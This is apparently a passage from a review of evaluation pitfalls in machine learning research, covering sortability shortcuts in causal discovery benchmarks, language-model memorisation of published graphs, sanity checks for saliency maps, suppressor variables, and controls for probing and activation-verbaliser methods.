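Kugler and colleagues also found a cue in the graphs themselves. They ran FLOP, an algorithm that narrows the answer to a set of graphs that imply the same independences, and picked one of these graphs at random. On uniformly random 50-variable graphs, where the independences already determine most directions, this beat DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM, even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. DirectLiNGAM did better on 50-variable chains, where the independences determine no directions. FLOP found the links in these chains, but their directions came from the random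 pick.

### Measuring what a cue explains

Researchers can check for any suspected cue by building a baseline that can use only that cue and comparing its score with the method's. Sortnregress is not quite such a baseline, because its regressions can find links without using the variances. A second baseline that runs the same regressions in a random order measures how well they do without the cue, and the difference between the two baselines' scores is how much sorting by variance adds.

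*Composable Causality* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for time series benchmarks, uses both baselines. Varsortability within a time step averaged 0.93 on its raw benchmark. Sorting by variance gave an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, the time series version of NOTEARS. The cue materially affected results on six of the nine benchmark variants, and the largest change was from 0.79 to 0.46 on seasonal data. It did not affect methods that ignore scale, such as PCMCI.

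If a baseline that uses only the cue scores as well as a method, the cue is enough to produce that score. The method may still have reached the score another way, as PC could by testing independences. Rerunning the method without the cue is a more direct test, provided that removing the cue changes nothing else. For NOTEARS, standardising the data changes more than the cue, as Ng and colleagues' objection shows.

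### Language models and published graphs

Language models may get the answer from the variable names. A researcher can give a model a list of names, sometimes with data, and ask which variable causes which. Popular test graphs such as Asia, a small network about lung disease, appear in many publications, so they are probably in the training data. A model that has memorized the published graph can score as well as one that infers the causal relations.

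Several controls can help separate the two. Replacing the variable names with invented ones prevents recall, but it also prevents the model from using ordinary knowledge, such as that smoking causes cancer. Shuffling the real names among the variables means that a method that follows the names will return a familiar graph that no longer fits the data. Testing on relations published after the model's training cutoff rules out recall but still lets the model use ordinary knowledge.

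*Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) tests MosaCD, which combines independence tests with a language model's judgements, and other methods that use language models. It replaces the original names with invented ones (animals, colours and atoms). The table gives F1 scores with the original names, then with the invented ones.

| Method | Asia | Insurance | Hepar2 |
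|---|---|---|---|
| MosaCD | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.87 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.36 |
| Causal Disco | 0.86 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.22 | 0.92 → 0.25 |
| SCP | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.68 → 0.60 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Memorization baseline | 0.71 → 0.22 | 0.27 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.05 |

Without useful variable names, MosaCD's scores fell towards those of PC and similar methods. The drop reflects the loss of both graph recall and domain knowledge, and the paper does not attribute it to memorisation. The memorisation baseline scored only 0.11 on Hepar2 with the original names, so recall of the whole graph is unlikely to explain MosaCD's 0.72 there. Recall is a more plausible explanation on Asia, where the baseline scored 0.71.

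*Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested for memorisation by giving a model either the names or the descriptions of the variables, but not both. The structural Hamming distance (lower is better) was 27.3 to 31.3 on the Child network and about 119 on Hailfinder. Child has only 25 links, so an empty graph would have scored better. The paper concludes that memorisation does not explain its method's results. The test makes it unlikely that the model can recite these graphs from names alone, but names and descriptions together might still trigger recall.

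*DMCD* (2026) presents a method that combines a language model with statistical tests, and checks it on an industrial dataset whose published graph labels the variables X₁ to Xₙ. If the model had produced a graph close to the published one from those labels alone, that would have suggested memorisation. The paper found no evidence of memorisation in this check or in others, such as asking the model to complete sentences from the benchmark papers.

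Disguising the names may not be enough to hide a network's identity. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) used the language model Claude to audit the disguised names in its experiments. Claude rated several well-known networks, including Asia, Alarm and Child, very easy to identify, and it matched the disguised names to the originals for the best-known ones. Its estimates of how much causal information the names leaked correlated only weakly with how much the language model improved the results (−0.19 or −0.09, depending on the prompt). This is some evidence that the improvement did not come from leakage, but the estimates are themselves a model's judgements.

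### When real data contain the cue

Kugler and colleagues argue that a cue such as varsortability could also be a legitimate assumption. Causal discovery already relies on untestable assumptions, such as equal noise variances, and they see no agreed standard for preferring those assumptions to ones based on such cues.

Herman and colleagues had earlier argued that varsortability is unphysical, because a variable's variance depends on its units, and the number of its recorded ancestors depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a researcher drops X from the chain, Y still has a variance of 2, although it now has no recorded cause. This is a good argument against expecting varsortability in general, but variance could still follow the causal order in a particular field where the variables share a unit.

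Evidence from real data is scarce because measuring sortability requires the true graph. Lohse and Wahl examined river flows, where geography gives the causal order, and the Causal Chamber, a physical device whose causal relations the experimenter controls. Their abstract reports high varsortability for both, but their introduction puts the rivers near 0 and the chamber near 1. Either way, variance is informative about the causal order in both datasets. But if the introduction is right, sorting the rivers by increasing variance would reverse their causal order, and a user without the true graph could not tell which way to sort. In the Sachs protein data, varsortability was 0.57 and R²-sortability was 0.82. Despite the high R²-sortability, R²-SortnRegress had a mean SHD of 14.4, closer to the 16.2 of a random order than to PC's 11.4.

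### What reviews of evaluation recommend

Reisach and colleagues recommend that benchmark studies report both kinds of sortability and the scores of the sorting baselines. *CausalProfiler* (2025) criticises synthetic evaluations because they rely on simple mechanisms, often omit robustness checks, and test methods only where their answers are identifiable. It calls for experiments across a wide, clearly defined range of assumptions.

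Kugler and colleagues want researchers to vary one assumption gradually until a method fails, and to publish the failures. In their experiments, DirectLiNGAM got worse as the noise approached a Gaussian distribution, while FLOP was unaffected. As the graphs became denser, FLOP got worse and DirectLiNGAM held up comparatively well. A benchmark with only one noise distribution and one graph density could therefore have favoured either method.

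More realistic data avoid some of these choices. *CausalArena* (2026) lists resources based on rivers, factory production and physical devices, but notes that most cover only one domain or type of system. Faltenbacher and colleagues' review of recent criticism cites a study by Nastl and Hardt of 16 real datasets, in which the variables that PC, FCI and a third method selected as causes predicted outcomes in new settings no better than the full set of available variables. That comparison needs no simulated graph, but it measures how well the selected variables predict outcomes, not whether they are causes.

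## Attribution maps on random networks and irrelevant features

When researchers apply an attribution method to an image classifier, they usually display the pixel scores as a map. The map for a photograph of a bird might convincingly highlight the bird even if the network had learned nothing about birds.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) illustrated this risk in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no network or training data, yet its output looked much like the maps from several popular attribution methods. They proposed two tests of whether a method depends on what a network has learned.

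### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test compares the map from a trained network with the map for the same image after the researcher replaces some weights with random values. In the cascading version, the researcher randomises the output layer first, then works down towards the input, computing a new map at each step. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact.

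The label test trains a second network of the same architecture on shuffled labels until it fits more than 95% of the training images. It can do this only by memorising those images, and its accuracy on new images stays at chance. If a method gives both networks the same map, the map cannot explain how the images relate to their true labels.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in several ways. The Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixel scores, either signed or absolute. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. They also correlated histograms of the edge directions in the two maps. The networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller ones trained on MNIST handwritten digits.

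| Method | How it scores the input | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | How strongly each region supports the class in the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | The gradient times the pixel's value | Signs change, object's outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient between a blank image and the real one, times the pixel's difference from blank | Signs change, object's outline remains |
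| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Guided backpropagation times GradCAM | Almost no change |

Shuffling the labels gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially, as did maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

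The two methods in the middle of the table keep the digit's outline because they multiply by the input. A black MNIST pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the weights are. The signs of the remaining scores depend on the weights, and the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes the test when the scores keep their signs, which agrees with the original results. The warning still applies to anyone who judges a map by its outline or displays only absolute values.

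### Edges without training

To see how an untrained network can produce edges in an attribution map, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer. The network slides a small filter over the image, passes each result through a ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units, those with positive output. In an even area, neighbouring units are usually all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, only some units are active, so the gradient changes.

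Take a long row of pixels in which the brightness jumps from 1 to 5, and an arbitrary filter with the weights 3, −1 and −1 for the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour. The filter's result is 1 in the dark part and 5 in the bright part, so those units are active. For the last dark pixel it is 3 − 1 − 5 = −3, and for the first bright pixel it is 3 − 5 − 5 = −7, so those two units are inactive. For the three pixels on each side of the jump, the gradients are

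1, −2, −1, 3, 2, 1

and everywhere else the gradient is 1. The map marks the edge although nobody trained the filter.

The plain gradient also marks edges here, so this example cannot explain why guided backpropagation still marks them in deep networks while the gradient does not. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that under certain conditions guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image and is unaffected by random weights.

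### When both networks deserve the same map

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task can make the maps from trained and random networks similar. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so highlighting the digit may be correct for both networks. ImageNet photographs often have a single centred object, which could have the same effect.

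They therefore designed tasks in which training should change the map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the altered images. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another the digit. They also placed pairs of ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. In their examples, the guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of random networks. On the tasks with several objects, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object.

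Yona and Greenfeld describe the problem as confounding by the task. But the test compares two networks on the same image, so it may be more accurate to say that the effect of training on the map varies by task. Their evidence also consists of example maps compared by eye, a practice the original study warned against. Even so, a method that did not depend on the network could not have highlighted the espresso for one network and both pictures for another. The claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model is therefore wrong. The narrower finding that its maps look much the same for trained and untrained networks on ordinary image classification still holds.

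Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the model. They worry that this requirement may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested met it.

### What survives the randomisation

Binder and colleagues found that the methods ranked differently on another kind of test. In each image, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest attribution scores and measured how far the network's output for the class fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. LRP passes the output score back through the network according to each unit's contribution.

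They attribute part of the discrepancy to randomising from the top down, which leaves much of the network's processing intact:

- If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should continue to leave the grass out.
- Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores and LRP maps changed little, and the maps were right to stay the same.
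- Strongly active units tend to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random.

A theorem in their paper quantifies the last point. It considers two equally large groups of units, one at least ten times as active as the other, whose connections to the next unit all have random, normally distributed weights with a mean of zero. The chance that both groups' contributions have the same sign and the less active group's is larger is at most about 3%.

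These arguments explain why maps remain similar in the early steps of the cascade. They are less convincing for the last step, where every layer is random, including the lower ones. Guided backpropagation maps still barely changed at that step.

The other part of the discrepancy comes from noise. For each pair of patches A and B, one factor of the SSIM is

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

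where C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returned random noise would therefore get an almost perfect score on the weight test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain why they do so well. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map but should not rank the methods that pass. They concede that their blurring test is imperfect too, because it creates unrealistic images and its results depend on how the researcher alters them.

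### Revised tests and their use

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two corrections, one of which randomises the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it. With this smoothing, the gradient methods did worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains a small part of the differences.

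The other correction does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into a histogram and calculates its entropy, H, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. The result is

(H for the randomised network − H for the trained network) / H for the trained network

The reasoning is that a map of a random network should contain less information and so have higher entropy. An edge detector gets exactly zero because its map never changes, and random noise gets about zero because its entropy is the same before and after. The drawback is that the histogram ignores location, so the result would also be zero if the same scores moved from the object to the background.

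The entropy test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, contrary to the 2018 results. It also gave random maps lower scores than the original test did, but in some settings LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked below the random maps.

Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable each version of the test was. A reliable test should give stable results when the images or weights change slightly and different results when they change drastically. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and was not the best in any of the 16 combinations of dataset, network and attribution methods. The entropy version was best in nine and the smoothed version in seven, though many differences were small and no score exceeded 0.74.

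The maps from every attribution method tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomisation, so every method passed the yes-or-no version of the test. That version is of little use until researchers decide how much change to require.

Developers still use the original procedure to validate new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises an image classifier called HiT layer by layer from the top and finds little correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation. This shows only that the maps depend on the weights. It does not establish the paper's claim that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", because noisy maps would also have a low correlation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal hypothesis test, with randomised networks providing the null scores.

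### Suppressor variables

A map can describe a network correctly and still mislead its reader about the data. Suppose that the target is y = z and a model has two inputs:

- x₁ = z + d
- x₂ = d

Here z and d are independent, each with variance 1. In a photograph, x₁ might be the brightness of a pixel on an object, which depends on the object and the lighting, and x₂ the brightness of a background pixel, which depends only on the lighting.

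The input x₁ alone explains half the variance of y. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly because (z + d) − d = z. Its gradient is therefore 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, although x₂ is independent of y. A variable like x₂, which improves a prediction by removing noise from another input, is called a suppressor variable.

The score for x₂ is a false positive if it is read as a claim that x₂ is associated with y. It is correct as a claim about the model, because the output falls by 1 when x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays the same. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) cites the argument that people often assume a feature is associated with the target when told that it is important. It also warns that a suppressor may appear twice as important as the informative feature. This would happen here if x₂ were recorded as d/2, because the perfect model would then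 be x₁ − 2x₂.

Causal discovery would treat x₂ differently. The PC algorithm would find x₂ and y independent, delete the link between them and draw arrows from both variables to x₁. But x₂ does give information about y once x₁ is known, and the model uses that information.

Randomising the weights does not expose the problem, because a random linear model has different weights and therefore a different gradient, so the gradient passes the test. Tests that remove an input and measure the change in the output, such as the blurring test, would also count x₂ as important.

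A method can give x₂ a score of zero by taking the correlations between inputs into account. One way is to multiply the model's weights by the covariances of the inputs, which gives each input's covariance with the output. The variance of x₁ is 2, that of x₂ is 1, and their covariance is 1:

- x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derived the scores that popular methods assign in a two-variable example of this kind. Several methods could not give the suppressor a score of zero when the inputs were correlated. All the methods that succeeded used the correlations in the training data.

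The researchers behind that analysis, who include Stefan Haufe, have also built benchmarks with known answers. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) reports that on their earlier benchmark of linear problems, some of the most popular methods wrongly gave significant importance to suppressors. *XAI-TRIS* extends the approach to nonlinear problems. Its images contain shapes made of four blocks, as in Tetris, and the position of the shape shows which pixels matter. In the version that *EXACT* (2024) describes, one class has a T-shape near the top left and the other an L-shape near the bottom right. Smoothing the background noise makes pixels outside the shape correlate with pixels inside it, which turns the outside pixels into suppressors. *EXACT* reports that the methods marked these pixels as important, which lowered their benchmark scores.

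These benchmarks score attribution maps as claims about the data, so a method loses points for accurately reporting that a network uses a feature to subtract background noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) presents PatternLocal, a method designed to avoid highlighting these features, called suppressors, and reports fewer such attributions on *XAI-TRIS*. This helps a scientist looking for variables related to a disease, but an engineer who wants to know what the network responds to would need the suppressors in the map.

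### Planted cues and false alarms

Engineers often want to know whether a network relies on a cue unrelated to the task. One network trained to detect hip fractures, for example, relied on the type of scanner. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal such a cue when the network uses it, and whether they falsely indicate reliance on the cue when it does not.

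The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To test whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to new images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, and normal if fewer than 10% did so for every cue and class. The normal networks serve as a negative control because they are known to rely little on the cues.

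In the tag case, the ideal map of a spurious network highlights only the tag. The table lists the SSIM between this ideal map and the actual maps of images with a tag, first for the spurious network and then for the normal one.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
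| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first value in each pair suggests that the methods find the tag, but the second shows that much of this agreement does not depend on the network using the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it. Guided backpropagation had the highest values in both conditions, as one would expect, because it highlights edges and a printed tag has many.

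The study compares these values with a baseline of random images, whose SSIM is below 0.005. This comparison is too easy because two maps of the same image will share structure for many reasons. The normal network is a better baseline, and the largest difference from it was 0.21.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one, so the study also compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on ordinary images. The SSIM ranged from 0.32 to 0.75, and the study concludes that the maps would not reliably alert an engineer to the problem. The lower values are hard to interpret because two normal networks trained separately would also produce somewhat different maps. The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag, and all four methods performed poorly on it even when the researchers knew what to look for.

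The study also tested TCAV, which measures how much a network's prediction depends on a concept the user defines with examples. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned that it might rely on a spurious cue. For a classifier that did rely on one, the median rating was 4 without an explanation. With SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of influential training images, it was 3 among people who had not been warned. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group had a median below 3, at 2. The study concludes that unwarned users did not clearly reject the faulty classifier with any method. The explanations may still have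 helped a little, since unwarned users of SmoothGrad and TCAV gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4.

These results are for images. According to the study, Bastings and colleagues ran a similar test on text and found that success depended on the task, the cue and the dataset. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) revisited unknown cues with a score that can be used to compare all types of explanation. Its subtitle is more optimistic, with the claim that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting these cues. But even if explanations differ measurably between spurious and normal networks, an engineer usually has no normal copy of the network for comparison.

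## Probes on random labels and random networks

A probe can also give a convincing result on a network that has learned nothing relevant. Suppose a probe predicts with 97% accuracy whether a word is a noun or a verb. The network may have learned to represent parts of speech, or the probe may be identifying each word and using an answer memorised from its own training examples, such as that "dog" is nearly always a noun. Even an untrained network preserves enough information about its input for this to work. Researchers use random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise, and random networks to measure how much of its accuracy requires a trained network.

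### A random label for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test of memorisation. In their main example, the real task is to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a sentence. In the control task, the researcher picks a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and uses it wherever that word occurs, in both training and test sentences. If the tag for "run" is preposition, "run" counts as a preposition in both "they run home" and "a long run". A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

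The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Ordinary label shuffling would not measure how much a probe can memorise. If every occurrence of "dog" had its own random tag, the probe could learn nothing that applied to new sentences, so its test accuracy would stay near chance whatever its capacity.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, training them on about 40,000 sentences. Their second task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. A subject, for example, depends on its verb. In the control version, each word always points to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The probes' hidden layers have 1,000 units unless stated otherwise.

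| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

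On part-of-speech tagging, the hidden layer added 0.1 points to the real score and 21.6 to the control score, so it mostly added capacity to memorise. Shrinking it to 10 units removed much of that capacity while barely lowering the real score. Dropout, the usual way to regularise a probe, did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there.

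High selectivity does not show that training produced the property. A linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6 when ELMo's upper layers were replaced with an untrained network and its trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words before the network adds context) were kept. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, but the untrained network's activations may encode it too. The review also describes control tasks simply as random labels for inputs, omitting the rule that each word keeps its label. Without that rule, the control score would be near chance and any accurate probe would look selective.

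Random labels can be assigned to test for whatever shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning, patched into another run, will recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) than the second control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

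### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to weakening probes on purpose. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction loss cannot be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the property and the activations. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse. The best possible solution to a control task is a simple lookup table. Selectivity therefore penalises a probe for memorising facts about words, although such facts are part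 of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues also conclude from their definition that if a network gives every sentence different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, because the sentence can in principle be recovered from them. The same is true of a random network that keeps sentences distinct, so the mutual information between activations and parts of speech cannot show what a network has learned.

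They compared BERT, a widely studied language model, with word embeddings that ignore context. For English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and the probe on the embeddings left 0.39. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. Its activations also identify the word, so in theory it can never do worse than the embeddings, and its worse results reflect imperfect probes. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but do not propose a way to measure this.

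In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) count the bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. In the online version, the sender transmits a first block of labels without a model. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label.

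Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and encoding the first 100 takes one bit each. If a probe trained on those 100 gives every later label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If a second probe does no better than chance until it has trained on 400 labels, and then matches the first, the total is about 400 + 600 × 0.152 = 491 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs more data to reach that accuracy.

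On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Voita and Titov treat these accuracies as misleading, but the difference has a simple explanation. A word completely determines its control tag, whereas its real part of speech can depend on context, which these embeddings lack. The online code was longer for the control task (302 kilobits) than for the real tags (173 kilobits), which shows that the real tags were much easier to learn.

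They also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random orthonormal matrices. On a different part-of-speech dataset, the code length was 462 kilobits for the embeddings, 294 for the random layers and 192 for the first trained layer, so the random layers achieved about 60% of the trained layer's reduction. Code length separates the random and trained networks more clearly than accuracy, which was 95.7% for the random network and 97.8% for the trained one. The reduction from the random layers also confirms that they make context available to a probe.

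*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the idea that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method uses a prompt to extract the property from a language model. The method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This gap made it the least selective method in the study, although another test in the study had indicated the opposite. Activations that identify the word already contain most of what a control task requires. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and selectivity is hard to compare across networks.

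### Trained networks against 100 random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* examines how much a trained network improves on random ones. It first reproduces the salmon result with 300 sentences from film reviews and a BERT model with random weights. Without a correction for multiple tests, some directions in the activations correlate significantly with whether the review is positive. The correlations are weak and, according to the paper, unlikely to survive a correction.

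Its three main experiments compare a trained network with 100 randomised ones. Each experiment uses 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other nine.

| | Sentiment | Parts of speech | Place coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | BERT-base | BERT-base | Pythia-160M |
| Data | 1,000 film review sentences | 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003 | Names of places around the world |
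| Probe | Linear, on the average activation of a sentence | Logistic regression, on each word | Ridge regression, on the average activation of a name |
| Random weights | Whole network | Whole network | Everything except the embeddings |
| Against guessing | Every layer far better | Large effects | Embeddings far better |
| Against random networks | No layer distinguishable | Only the middle layers better | Late layers better |

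A probe can predict sentiment from a random BERT because the network still gives each word its own vector, and the average over a sentence retains some information about which words it contains. The probe can then learn that the vector for "terrible" indicates a negative review.

For places, the probe predicted latitude and longitude, and its score was R², the share of the variation it explained on held-out names. R² was about 0.45 at the embeddings and still about 0.38 at the last layer, after the random blocks. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. That figure depends on both the size of the gain and how little the random networks varied, and the paper calls the trained layers' improvement slight.

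According to the paper, equal probe scores on BERT and on a version with random layers do not show that BERT's outer layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is available from the embeddings and survives the random layers.

A tie also doesn't prove that training added nothing. At the 0.05 level, a non-significant result means at least five of the 100 random networks scored as high as the trained one. With BERT's 768-dimensional activations, each sentiment probe had to fit 768 weights from 900 sentences, and noise from so few examples could hide a real advantage. The paper also reports that the advantage over random networks grew in later layers. However, Hewitt and Liang cite an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which less training data for the probe made the trained network's advantage clearer. Repeating the paper's sentiment test at several sample sizes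 would help settle this. A positive control would also help, and the paper suggests a task whose answer a linear probe cannot read from the individual words.

The number of random networks also limits which results can be significant. With 100 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would set the threshold at 0.0042, which no layer could reach with fewer than 239 random networks. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would count the middle layers as significant if at least three of them beat all 100 random networks.

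### Choosing what to randomise

The place experiment randomised Pythia's later blocks but kept its trained embeddings, which already contain learned geography. This isolates what the later blocks add, whereas randomising the embeddings too would count everything the network learned.

| Null | Question the comparison answers | Can it change a linear probe's score? |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Did training anywhere in the network help the probe? | Yes |
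| Blocks random, embeddings kept | Did the trained blocks add anything to the embeddings? | Yes |
| One block random | Does the score depend on what this block learned? | Only at or after that block |
| Activations rotated at the studied layer | Does the finding depend on the choice of axes? | No |
| Labels shuffled between cases | Are the activations related to the labels at all? | Yes |
| One random label per word | How well can the probe memorise words? | Yes |

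*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends rotating activations as a low-compute null because it doesn't require retraining the network. But this null is useless for a linear probe. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and a probe has weights (1, 2), so its output is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. A quarter turn changes the activation to (−4, 3). Turning the weights the same way gives (−2, 1), and the output is again 8 + 3 = 11. Every linear probe has such a counterpart, so retraining on rotated activations produces the same predictions. This also holds for ridge regression, because its penalty depends on the length of the weight vector, which rotation preserves. Every null score therefore equals the observed score, and the p-value is always 1.

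Rotation is informative for methods that depend on the axes, such as those that interpret single neurons. Rotating the activations at one layer can also affect a linear probe at a later layer, because the layers in between then receive input they were not trained on.

Shuffled-label controls have the opposite weakness of being too easy to pass. The sentiment probes would almost certainly pass one on a random BERT, because even its activations are related to the labels.

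### Language models that describe activations

Some recent methods replace the probe with a second language model, the verbaliser, which takes a target model's activations as input and describes them or answers questions about them. A verbaliser has far more capacity than a probe, and it has extensive knowledge from its own training. The control is to withhold the activations and check whether the answers get worse.

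In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared two methods with a control. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the verbaliser without special training. LIT supplies the activations of every token and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about them. In the control, the same type of model received only the original text and the question. The benchmark covers six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. One experiment used Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbaliser, and the other used Ministral 8B for both.

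| What the verbaliser received | Llama accuracy | Ministral accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All activations (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better on average than the text alone. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations at layer 15, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. Average accuracy was again 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore succeed on the benchmark by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. This does not prove that LIT works that way, but the benchmark results do not rule it out.

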